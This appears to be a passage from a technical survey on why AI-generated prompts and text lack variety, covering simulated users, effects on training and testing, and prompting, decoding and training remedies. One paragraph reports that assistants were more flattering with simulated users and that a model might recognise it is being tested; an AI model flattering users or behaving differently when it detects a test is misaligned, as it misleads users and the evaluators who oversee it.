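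### A model trained to be the user

Naous and colleagues made the most direct comparison of first messages. They had GPT-4o write a short summary of what the user wanted in each WildChat conversation, leaving out the details. They then trained UserLM-8b to produce the user's side of the conversation. It generates the first message from the summary alone, each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a signal that the user has left. This reverses prompt masking, because the user's messages are the training target and the assistant's answers are the context. They trained on about 344,000 conversations, and no user in the test set appeared in the training data.

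They tested it on PRISM, a separate set of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 paid participants. Their variety score is the share of different words in two first messages that appear in only one of them. "Can you write a poem about a heron" and "can you write a story about a weir" contain nine different words between them, four of which appear in only one message, so the score is 44%. The score for the first of these and "heron poem pls, 8 lines" is 80%. They averaged the score over pairs from 2,000 first messages.

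| Who writes the user's messages | Variety of first messages | Perplexity on real users' messages | Average confidence of an AI detector that a person wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (assistant) | 81.4% | 20.8 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (assistant) | 81.3% | 36.3 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | not reported | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | not reported | 3.3% |
| UserLM-8b | 94.6% | 7.4 | 80.2% |
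| People | 94.0% | – | 90.2% |

On average, two messages from GPT-4o share about a quarter of their words, while messages from two people share 6%. GPT-4o's overlap was this high even though Naous and colleagues had instructed the assistants to avoid long messages and make occasional typos.

Long messages get lower variety scores because nearly all of them contain words like "the" and "to", so part of the gap may come from length. Random strings would score close to 100%, so a score near the human one doesn't prove that the model chooses words as people do. UserLM-8b's low perplexity on real users' messages is better evidence of that, though neither figure measures rare words separately.

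Fine-tuning on user messages worked better from a base model than from an assistant, and UserLM-8b was built from an 8B base model. The larger assistant was the worse starting point. On PRISM, the user model built from the 8B assistant had a perplexity of 27.3, compared with 18.5 for the one built from the 1B assistant. Naous and colleagues think that post-training moves assistants away from ordinary human writing, partly because much of their training data is generated by models, so fine-tuning has to change them more to make them write like users.

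They also conclude that larger assistants are not better at playing users, but their results support this on some measures more than others. Of the six scores in their main comparison, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three, including the variety of first messages, but far worse on staying in the role. When its conversation partner asked for help with a quiz question, GPT-4o stopped playing the user and offered an answer about 61% of the time. The two Llama assistants also split the scores three to three, though some differences were too small to matter. UserLM-8b, which was trained on users' messages, beat its 1B version on all six. Size therefore seems to help a model trained this way, but to have little predictable benefit for an assistant playing a user.

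Measuring the vocabulary of a whole dataset can miss these differences. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured lexical diversity in seven datasets they class as human and eight they class as synthetic, using a score of roughly how many words pass before a text becomes repetitive. The human datasets scored from 58 to 87 and the synthetic ones from 53 to 77, so a score between 58 and 77 could belong to either. The average turn in WildChat has 519 tokens, which suggests the counts include assistants' answers as well as users' requests. In that case, much of the "human" text came from ChatGPT.

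### Simulated people have similar concerns

Generated prompts can differ from human ones in subject as much as in wording. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back to talk to four models on topics such as emotional wellbeing or something controversial in their country. They then gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, including the person's own description of their values, and had it take part in the same experiment.

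The simulated participants often discussed universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration and news from after GPT-4o was trained. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training data and to safety training that makes it avoid political subjects.

They also measured the distance in meaning between the messages of every two participants on the same topic, and compared the distribution of distances for people with the distribution for their simulations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, was above 0.90 on every topic. This means that, for some cutoff distance, the share of simulated pairs closer together than the cutoff was more than 90 percentage points higher than the share of human pairs. The gap was widest for emotional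 wellbeing, where the people differed most from each other.

A model scored the style of each real or simulated user from 1 to 10. People averaged 7.28 for naturalness (informality, mistakes and short fragments), while the simulations averaged 2.27. The simulations also recited their profiles more, scoring 3.62 for this compared with 1.36 for people. The detailed profiles evidently gave the simulations things to say without changing their style.

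In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) found much the same with newer models and people who wanted help with code. They sorted real and simulated conversations by type of user behaviour and counted how many of the types in the real conversations also appeared in the simulated ones. Adding a persona, a short description of an imaginary person with a suitable background, usually lowered that number.

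Their fix takes the decision about what kind of user to be away from the model:

1. A model compares small groups of real conversations and lists the ways in which the users differ. From 600 conversations this gave 84 attributes in one version and 465 in another.
2. A model labels every conversation with the attributes it shows, which gives their frequencies and the combinations they come in.
3. For each new simulated user, a program draws a set of attributes at random, according to those frequencies.
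4. The model plays a user with that set.

Suppose 20% of real users paste an error message and write nothing else. A model asked to behave like a realistic user might do this 1% of the time, because it isn't the most typical behaviour. The program would instruct the model to do this 20% of the time, and the model can do it when told to. The table gives the share of real behaviour types covered, using the shorter list of attributes.

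| Model playing the user | Plain instruction | With a persona | With sampled attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40% | 36% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% |

A type counts as covered if a single simulated user falls into it, so coverage ignores proportions. Triaridis and colleagues also measured the gap between the simulated and real mixes of behaviour, and this fell too, by 9% for GPT-5-mini and by about half for Kimi. With a plain instruction, GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as GPT-4o, so models have made some progress without any fix. The method needs a few hundred real conversations of the right kind, and it can only reproduce differences that the mining step identifies.

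Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that a simulator fills any gap in its description of a user with generic behaviour, and that age, job and interests reveal almost nothing about how a person types. They had a model describe a real user from a conversation, had a simulator act on the description, and compared the result with the original conversation. The comparison showed what the description had left out, and the model revised it. A judge model's rating of the match rose from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10 after one revision and to 6.1 after ten. Mehri and colleagues then trained a small model to write the better description straight away, and its simulated users were more varied as a group.

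Maths problems are also prompts, written for students instead of chatbots. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,477 problems from a published school curriculum with problems that six models wrote for the same twenty units, and sorted them by what the student has to do. About 49% of the human problems required the student to compute something, compared with 81% of the generated ones. In about another 15% of the generated problems, the student had to construct something, such as a graph. Finding the flaw in someone's reasoning and matching an equation to its graph each accounted for less than 1% of the generated problems.

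Tan and colleagues also measured similarity before and after replacing every name and number with a label, so that "Jada has 30 apples" and "Omar has 12 apples" would count as the same sentence. The generated problems were still more alike than the human ones after the replacement. When prompts asked for varied problems, computation's share fell from 81% to 64% and the vocabulary grew, but some of the added variety was different numbers in the same kind of problem.

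Some of the difference may be because curriculum writers can see the whole unit and avoid setting the same exercise twice, whereas the models wrote each problem without seeing the others. People normally use models this way too, asking for one problem at a time, and teachers who each ask for one can't know that the others got the same problem.

### What generic prompts do to training

Generated requests can make good training data. In the *Self-Instruct* experiment, fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on real users' requests and human-written answers. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions beforehand, so it would have learned a great deal from almost any set of sensible requests. Generic requests become a problem later, when an assistant already follows instructions and has to learn to deal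 with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated this drawback in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, each in conversation with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. They compared each copy with the original assistant on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real WildChat users. A win rate of 50% would mean that the copy was no better than the original.

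| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| An assistant told to play a user | 55.4% |
| The same, but with a real person's first message | 59.9% |
| The same, with a description such as "be impatient" | 61.3% |
| A model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

The margin of error is just under three points. Replacing only the first message with a human one added about four and a half points, even though the simulator still wrote the rest. A larger role-playing model gave no clear improvement, but enlarging the fine-tuned model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75%.

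Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write blog posts, stories and personal statements with pairs of these assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original, so people showed almost no preference for it. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

The failed assistant's score from the judges used in training rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the simulator it had trained with. When it talked to the fine-tuned simulator, it scored 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with both, at 88.7 and 82.5. The failed assistant had learned to talk to a simulator that doesn't behave like real users. It did worse mainly in open-ended work like creative writing. There was no significant difference in maths and coding, probably because the way a user asks doesn't change which answers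 are correct.

### What they do to tests

A test with generic prompts can give an assistant too high a score. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 tasks, either maths word problems or short Python programs, and ran ten conversations for each. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. As the user, GPT-4o set out the task plainly and took a similar number of turns each time. UserLM-8b rephrased things, repeated itself and took from about two to seven turns.

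Realism probably explains only part of the 17-point fall. UserLM-8b added a demand that wasn't part of the task, such as forbidding a built-in function, in 44% of cases, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. It also passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a problem if the user never supplies the numbers. Real users also leave things out and change their minds, and it seems safe to say that they would lower the score too. But Naous and colleagues had no real users attempt these 65 tasks, so nobody knows whether the score would have fallen to 57% or only to 65%.

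The ranking of models is less sensitive to the prompts. In the PRISM-X experiment, the simulated participants ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people did, but they predicted an individual participant's favourite model only 32% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Unlike people, they also favoured models listed earlier. The model listed first won 45% of the simulated rankings and the one listed last won 7%, although the order was random. A developer might be able to use simulated users who all resemble each other to find out which of four models is best on average, provided the order is shuffled, but would learn very little from them about whom a model serves badly.

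Kirk and colleagues also found that the assistants were more flattering and more opinionated with simulated users than with people, though their replies were about as long. This is a problem for any test of behaviour that uses simulated users, and a worse one for safety tests, because a model might recognise that it is being tested. The AI detector easily recognised GPT-4o's imitation of a user, though this doesn't show whether a model under test would notice the same signs.

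If someone tested an assistant on Gemma's 10,000 requests, repetition would make about 7% of the score depend on whether the assistant could summarise *Pride and Prejudice*. The test would also be only as statistically precise as one with far fewer questions.

Generic prompts can work better when the aim is to get a judgement from a model. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 researchers and 15 models to write instructions for judging whether a document answers a search query. The researchers' wording was more varied, but some of their instructions worked badly, and the models' instructions were much more consistent. When GPT-4o made yes-or-no judgements, its average agreement with human judges was 0.43 with the models' instructions and 0.27 with the researchers', where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.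 When the judgements were on a four-point scale, the two groups tied.

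## Prompting and decoding changes that bring variety back

A developer who uses an assistant through another company's service usually can't retrain it, but can change the decoding settings, reword the request, or add text the model didn't write, such as a random word or the first half of a story written by a person.

### Why a higher temperature does little for openings

Raising the temperature flattens the next-token distribution, but this helps little when one opening has nearly all the probability. Suppose an assistant asked to write a user's request starts with "Can" 99% of the time, nine other sensible words have a 0.1% chance each, and 50,000 tokens that make no sense there share the last 0.1%.

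| Temperature | "Can" | Nine other sensible words | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 95.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 68.4% | 6.2% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 3.4% | 84.7% |

The nine sensible words never get much more than 6% of the probability, because the nonsense gains probability faster. Truncation would remove the nonsense, but at a temperature of 1.5, "Can" would still begin 92% of the requests.

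*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that applying a temperature to whole texts never changes which of two texts is more likely, and never makes an impossible text possible. If people begin with "My" more often than "Can" and the model does the reverse, no temperature will correct it. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and even then its distribution differed from the data's.

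Raising the temperature can even reduce variety, because decoding applies it to one token at a time. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that a higher temperature always makes a single choice more uncertain, but doesn't always do the same for text generated token by token. For example, a model might begin 90% of its jokes with "What", followed by any of ten equally likely jokes, and 10% with "Why", always followed by the same joke. The effective number of jokes is then about 11. At a temperature of 2, "Why" rises to 25%, so a single joke makes up a quarter of the output and the effective number falls to 9.9.

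Raising the temperature can reduce quality substantially. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter assistant on 120 open-ended prompts. A temperature of 1.5 recovered some variety but lowered the judge's score by 0.81 points out of 10. Generating several answers and voting among them regained only 0.17 points, which is within the margin of error.

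Temperature also did little for preference-trained models in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, a June 2026 study by Thennal D K and Hans Ole Hatzel. In their test, a judge reads one story and two others written to the same prompt, then picks which of the two has the more similar plot. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge picks the story by the same model. The study tested three successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. As temperature rose, self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% in the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, but barely moved in the two with preference training. Changing top-p had no consistent effect.

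They didn't test temperatures above 1, so their result applies only to the ordinary range. Their judge for this experiment was a small trained model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also finds that existing decoding rules, including top-k, top-p and min-p, often fail to recover meaningful variety.

### Asking for a different answer

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested how well asking for another answer works when a user dislikes one. They first collected ten answers from each of 20 assistants to each of 1,100 requests with many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". A classifier counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. GPT-4o's five published rolls of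 an imaginary 20-sided die were all between 13 and 17.

They then tried three changes to the prompt on 100 of the requests, with three assistants and eight answers each. Eight of the researchers answered the same requests for comparison.

- Paraphrasing the request each time helped only slightly.
- A system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to give each user a novel answer also helped only slightly. The model's input doesn't include other users' answers, so the instruction gives it nothing specific to avoid.
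- Asking for a different answer each time, with all the earlier answers still in the conversation, brought all three assistants to roughly the human level.

Eight people from one university are probably less varied than the public, so the human level here is a low one.

The story study tested a stricter version of the same idea, with worse results. Several models took turns writing stories for the same prompt. Each received all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and an instruction to write one as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled human stories. The two results are compatible because two plots can be different enough to interest a reader and still resemble each other more than they resemble anything a person wrote.

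Asking a model for further answers that differ from its earlier ones adds variety only within one conversation. If a developer starts a thousand separate conversations, the first answers come from the same narrow distribution, and the model writes each second answer to differ from nearly the same first one. Each further answer also takes more compute, because the model has to process all the earlier ones.

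### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The prompt tells the model to generate five responses with their probabilities, then gives the request, such as a joke about coffee. A program can pick one of the five, either with equal chance or according to the stated probabilities. To build a collection, the program can keep all five and repeat the prompt.

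The most likely answer to a request for one joke is one particular joke. In the paper's example, the model gave the same joke, about a coffee that "got mugged", five times out of five. The method works because lists rarely contain repeats, so the most likely answer to a request for five jokes is five different jokes. The table gives the average diversity in meaning of 30 answers to the same request, on the same scale as the Tulu 3 poems.

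| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 for stories and 2.1 for jokes, but a list without probabilities gave about 60% to 90% of that gain. For stories, the probabilities mattered more in human ratings, which scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 2.74 with one answer at a time, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, and probabilities added only 0.08.

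Verbalized Sampling also restored much of the diversity that post-training had removed. Tulu 3's diversity score on poems fell from 45.4 to 10.8 during post-training, and the method raised it to about 30.

The published examples also have more varied openings. When a story had to start "Without a goodbye,", three ordinary samples all continued with a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the three stories began with an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and the music stopping in a club. Zhang and colleagues did not count openings, so these examples are the only evidence that the method varies them.

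Zhang and colleagues used another model to judge quality. Typical poems scored in the low to mid 60s. The basic version of the method lowered the average score by 4.3 points on smaller assistants and 2.7 on larger ones. When the model reasoned before listing its answers, scores barely fell on smaller assistants and rose by 1.6 points on larger ones. On questions such as "Name a US state", 96% of the answers were correct, down from 100%. The researchers also report no loss on tests of commonsense reasoning and safety.

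#### Synthetic data and simulated people

The method's effect on training data is easier to judge than its effect on style. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions with each kind of prompt. Qwen3-32B wrote all the solutions, so only the questions differed. The team then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set and averaged their accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

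| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
| Lists of five | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, then more in the same conversation | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time was worse than no training. Adding probabilities to the lists gained 1.8 points over plain lists, slightly more than plain lists gained over no training.

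In another experiment, models played people being asked to donate to the charity Save the Children. With Verbalized Sampling, the simulated donations were closer to the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations. The simulated people also resisted more and changed their minds more often, but their language was still harder to read than real people's.

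Newer models may have less need for the probabilities that Verbalized Sampling asks for. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found that a plain request for a list often beat Verbalized Sampling and every other earlier method. They think this is because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per request, while earlier studies generated 8 to 32.

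### What the stated probabilities mean

The best evidence that the stated probabilities contain information comes from a test on the US states. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet state a probability for each state, averaged ten attempts, and compared the result with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a large collection of pretraining text. The two distributions were close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. The stated numbers evidently reflected the states' frequency in text, even though the model named only a few states when it had to pick one.

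That test suits the method unusually well, because there are only fifty possible answers and their frequencies are easy to look up. Jokes have no comparable frequencies. In the coffee example, the model gave its five jokes probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 0.62. The first figure would mean that nearly one coffee joke in five is the same pun on "latte", which is implausible. A program that draws jokes according to these numbers has to rescale them first so that they add up to 1, and even then they are at best a rough ranking of how typical each joke is.

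The probabilities a model states also don't match how often it gives each answer when asked directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model for a distribution over travel destinations, and separately asked it 300 times to name one. The stated distribution covered many destinations, while the single answers were concentrated on very few, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. The comparison used the stated distribution as its reference, so it doesn't show which is closer to real travellers' choices. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites other 2026 work that also found that stated probabilities diverge from the choices models make.

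The probabilities may be useful mainly as an instruction to the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers with probabilities below a threshold, variety increased as they lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.001. Asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a probability also increased variety. A developer can therefore use the method to get unusual answers without trusting the probabilities, but shouldn't use those probabilities to decide how often each kind of prompt appears in a dataset.

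### Randomness from outside the model

Lists have limits. If a list is too long, the answers get worse or start to repeat, and separate lists begin alike because the same prompt produces each one. Geng and colleagues avoid this by leaving the random choices to a program:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting and narrator.
2. It lists distinct options for one decision, and a random number generator picks one with equal probability.
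3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
4. The model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

Four decisions with five options each give 625 combinations, although the model lists only a few options at a time. Later options also depend on earlier choices, so a story set in ancient Rome can later include gladiators. The gain in variety persisted even when the model always chose its most likely token, because random numbers generated outside the model picked among the options.

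Geng and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different answers. They counted only answers that scored above 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers to the same request. With 256 answers per request from Claude Opus 4.8, their method scored 7.1 times as high as ordinary sampling on open-ended chat. About 55 of its answers were as varied as 256 answers from plain lists. These figures count finished answers and leave out the extra text the model generates while planning.

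The equal probabilities are a drawback when the goal is realistic user requests. If a model lists four ways to ask for help, each comes up 25% of the time, even if real users choose one of them 90% of the time. Triaridis and colleagues' method for simulating users avoids this by drawing attributes at the rates found in real conversations.

Simpler kinds of randomness help less. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word or sentence before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests 100 times and counted the different names among the roughly 1,000 that each request produced. With a random word, the median count rose from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding more words made no significant difference. They noticed no decline in the quality of the answers but didn't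 measure it, and they tested only lists.

Adding a random word to the prompt should help most at the opening, because without it every answer draws its first token from the same distribution. But the word may not change that distribution much, and the small effect on Claude suggests that it often doesn't.

*String Seed of Thought* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model a string of random characters and tells it to base its random choices on that string. Geng and colleagues found that a method of this kind needed nearly 38 times as many answers as their own to reach the same variety. Changing the language a model reasons in can also add variety. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0.

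### Starting from human text

People start writing from different experiences and ideas, but a model given the same short prompt always starts from the same place. Ghods, Liu and colleagues call this a "cold-start problem" in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*. They wrote the paper for a class at Princeton. It is undated, but they last accessed some of its references in May 2025.

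In one study, models received either a writing prompt from r/WritingPrompts or the first half of one of 100 stories from another Reddit forum, r/shortstories. With only a prompt, 30.8% of the words in GPT-4o's stories were distinct, compared with 35.7% in the human stories. When GPT-4o continued the human stories, the figures were 23.1% for GPT-4o and 23.0% for the human writers, and its stories were no more alike in meaning than the human ones. Giving the models 30% or 70% of each story instead of half made little difference. The study also reports that a source of randomness increased variety as effectively as human text did.

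Given half of a human-written story, three other models still used 4% to 10% fewer distinct words than the human writers. Every model's stories were also more positive than people's, with or without human text to start from.

The result is hard to interpret because the two conditions used different stories. The human writers' score fell from 35.7% to 23.0% between the two forums, so part of the gap may have closed because the human sample was less varied. The stories from r/shortstories were also about different things, and a model that continues 100 different stories will write 100 different texts, even if it would continue any one of them the same way every time. The authors note that their results are "more indicative of flaws with metrics measuring similarity" than of any general finding about models.

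Still, human text is a practical remedy because it supplies the opening instead of leaving it to the model. Its usefulness depends on how many different openings the developer can collect.

### Seeding with words from a frequency list

Frequency lists can supply rare words directly. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, October 2026) did this for six Southeast Asian languages, some with very little text online. For each sentence or paragraph, a program gave the model three human-written examples and 300 candidate words from a dictionary. About 30 of the words were among the 500 most common. The other 270 or so were less common words related to a randomly chosen topic, because unrelated rare words are hard to fit into one text.

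Within each group, the program drew words in proportion to their estimated frequency. Few of these languages have reliable word counts, so it used the frequency of each word's English equivalent. The model was told to use only the words that suited the text. The table shows results for paragraphs, averaged over Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The variety score is the share of words and short phrases that are distinct and consist only of words in the dictionary. Native speakers rated fluency from 1 to 5.

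| Language | Variety with examples only | Variety with examples and words | Fluency with examples only | Fluency with examples and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.55 | 0.72 | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 0.45 | 0.71 | 4.52 | 3.54 |
| Javanese | 0.24 | 0.47 | 4.23 | 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 0.26 | 0.52 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 0.19 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| Hitu | 0.04 | 0.51 | 2.12 | 2.83 |

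Adding a word list to the prompt increased variety in all six languages. In Hitu, this was largely because the list kept the models writing in the right language. In Indonesian, where the models rarely used words from other languages, the list must have broadened the vocabulary. As the researchers generated up to 1,000 sentences in Minangkabau and Hitu, repetition increased with every type of prompt, but the prompts with word lists still produced more varied text.

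Fluency fell where the word list was poor. The Vietnamese dictionary contained valid words that people seldom use and left out more familiar ones. The Javanese dictionary mainly covered the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, while the annotator spoke another dialect. A list of rare words can therefore make text sound unnatural if it favors obscure words over familiar ones or draws on a dialect the reader doesn't speak.

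Sinanta and colleagues didn't compare the models' word frequencies with those of human writers, test English, or train a model on the generated text. In principle, a developer could match the human rate of rare words directly. About 11.5% of the words in Yang and Pan's human documents, counting repeats, were rare, so a twenty-word English request would need about two. The program could give the model a few suitable rare words, and the developer could then count how many appeared in the finished requests.

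### Drafting with a base model

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) combines the variety of base models with the reliability of assistants. A base model writes drafts by continuing the pattern of three examples, and an assistant then corrects and improves each draft separately without changing its theme.

In one draft, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote a problem about taking 45 students on a trip in buses that hold 23 each. Its answer was one bus, with the other 22 students going in the school's van. The assistant kept the trip, ruled out the van, and changed the answer to two buses.

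Zhu and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine similarity between texts, where lower means more varied. For maths problems it was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the assistant, even though the base model ran at a lower temperature (0.7 instead of 1.0). The corrections hardly changed how similar the drafts were. Prompting narrowed the gap but usually didn't close it. When GPT-4o wrote several problems in one response, the similarity was 0.347. Telling it to write as different people lowered the similarity to 0.308, but mostly by changing incidental details.

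They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 school-level maths problems from GSM8K.

| Source of the training problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B assistant alone | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base model alone | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| Human-written problems | 26.6% |
| Base model drafts, Llama assistant corrects | 29.8% |
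| Llama assistant drafts, GPT-4o corrects | 30.8% |
| Base model drafts, GPT-4o corrects | 35.8% |

The best result was 13 points above GPT-4o alone, but variety in the drafts can explain only part of that gain. Drafts from the Llama assistant, corrected by GPT-4o, already scored 30.8%, so the correction step helped whichever model wrote the drafts. Using a base model for the drafts added another five points.

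For questions about Wikipedia articles and for coding problems, the 70B pair did slightly worse than the 70B assistant alone, unless GPT-4o made the corrections. The pair's advantage over the assistant also disappeared when the developers had about 100 human examples to choose from instead of three. The method therefore suits developers who have very few human examples. It also requires a base model, which many companies don't release.

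Zhu and colleagues didn't count rare words, and the correction step could remove some of them. Llama 3 replaced specialised words in Huang and colleagues' rewriting test, and an assistant correcting a draft could do the same while leaving the subject, and so the similarity score, nearly unchanged.

### The changes compared

None of these studies compared the share of rare words in model text with the share in human text, as Yang and Pan did for GRAFT, and none counted how often answers began with the same words. The evidence behind the entries for rare words and openings is therefore indirect or missing.

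| Change | Rare words | Openings | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | More varied words in stories; rare-word share not tested in assistants | Little change expected when one opening dominates; not tested | Fell by 0.81 out of 10 at a temperature of 1.5 |
| Asking for a different answer each time | Not tested | Not tested | Two of three assistants matched or beat people on a combined score for variety and quality |
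| A list of answers | Not tested | Not tested | Fell by 1 to 2 points |
| Answers with probabilities | Not tested | More varied in published examples; not counted | Fell by 3 to 4 points, or not at all on average when the model reasoned first |
| Decisions made by a random number generator | Not tested | More varied narrators in one example; not counted | Variety counted only among answers of near-normal quality |
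| A random word before the request | Not tested | Not tested | Not measured |
| The first part of a human story | GPT-4o matched people on distinct words; rare words not counted | Supplied by a person | Not measured |
| Words from a frequency list | More distinct words in six languages; rare words not counted | Not tested | More fluent in three languages, less in Vietnamese and Javanese, slightly less in Indonesian |
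| Base model drafts, assistant corrects | Not tested | Not tested | More realistic than uncorrected drafts; better training data in most tests |

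## Training changes that keep rare words and varied openings

Prompting and decoding work with the probabilities a model has already learned, but developers can change those probabilities by altering the training objective or data. Researchers have tried such changes at each stage of training, though they have mostly counted distinct words or ideas, and seldom rare words or openings.

### Penalising repeated and common words in pretraining

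Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed maximum-likelihood training for dull text. They trained a model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and recorded its most likely next word at every position in a held-out text. Those guesses included 11,600 different words, while the real text had 18,900. This gap is weak evidence against maximum-likelihood training, because even a model with perfect probabilities would show one. For example, the most likely next word in the letters sentence is always "box".

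Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the log loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct word. $C_t$ is the set of words that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives one of these words a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. Common words have nearly always appeared earlier in a passage, so the penalty usually applies to them.

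In a second step, the model writes its own continuations of passages, and the loss penalises every word in a repeated phrase. This step took only 1,500 updates.

| Training | Distinct words, greedy choice | Distinct words, beam search | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy choice | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 10,800 | 9,500 | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on earlier words | 13,200 | 11,700 | 28.3% | 26.9 |
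| Both penalties | 15,400 | 19,100 | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 19,800 | 19,800 | 0.6% | – |

With beam search, the model trained on both penalties came close to the human count, and perplexity barely rose. Crowdworkers preferred its text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. When the ordinary model used top-p sampling at 0.9, crowdworkers preferred the penalized model's text in 59% of comparisons, which was not a statistically significant difference, but language researchers preferred it in 83%.

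Unlikelihood training did not become standard, probably because random sampling fixes most of the problem without retraining. The penalty also distorts probabilities that were correct. Suppose a story has already mentioned "sedge", and the true chance that the word comes next is 30%. If $\alpha$ is 1 and no other word carries a penalty, the loss is lowest when the model gives "sedge" a probability of about 18%. Writers often repeat a rare word or a name after introducing it, so this error can make the model leave out rare words where they belong.

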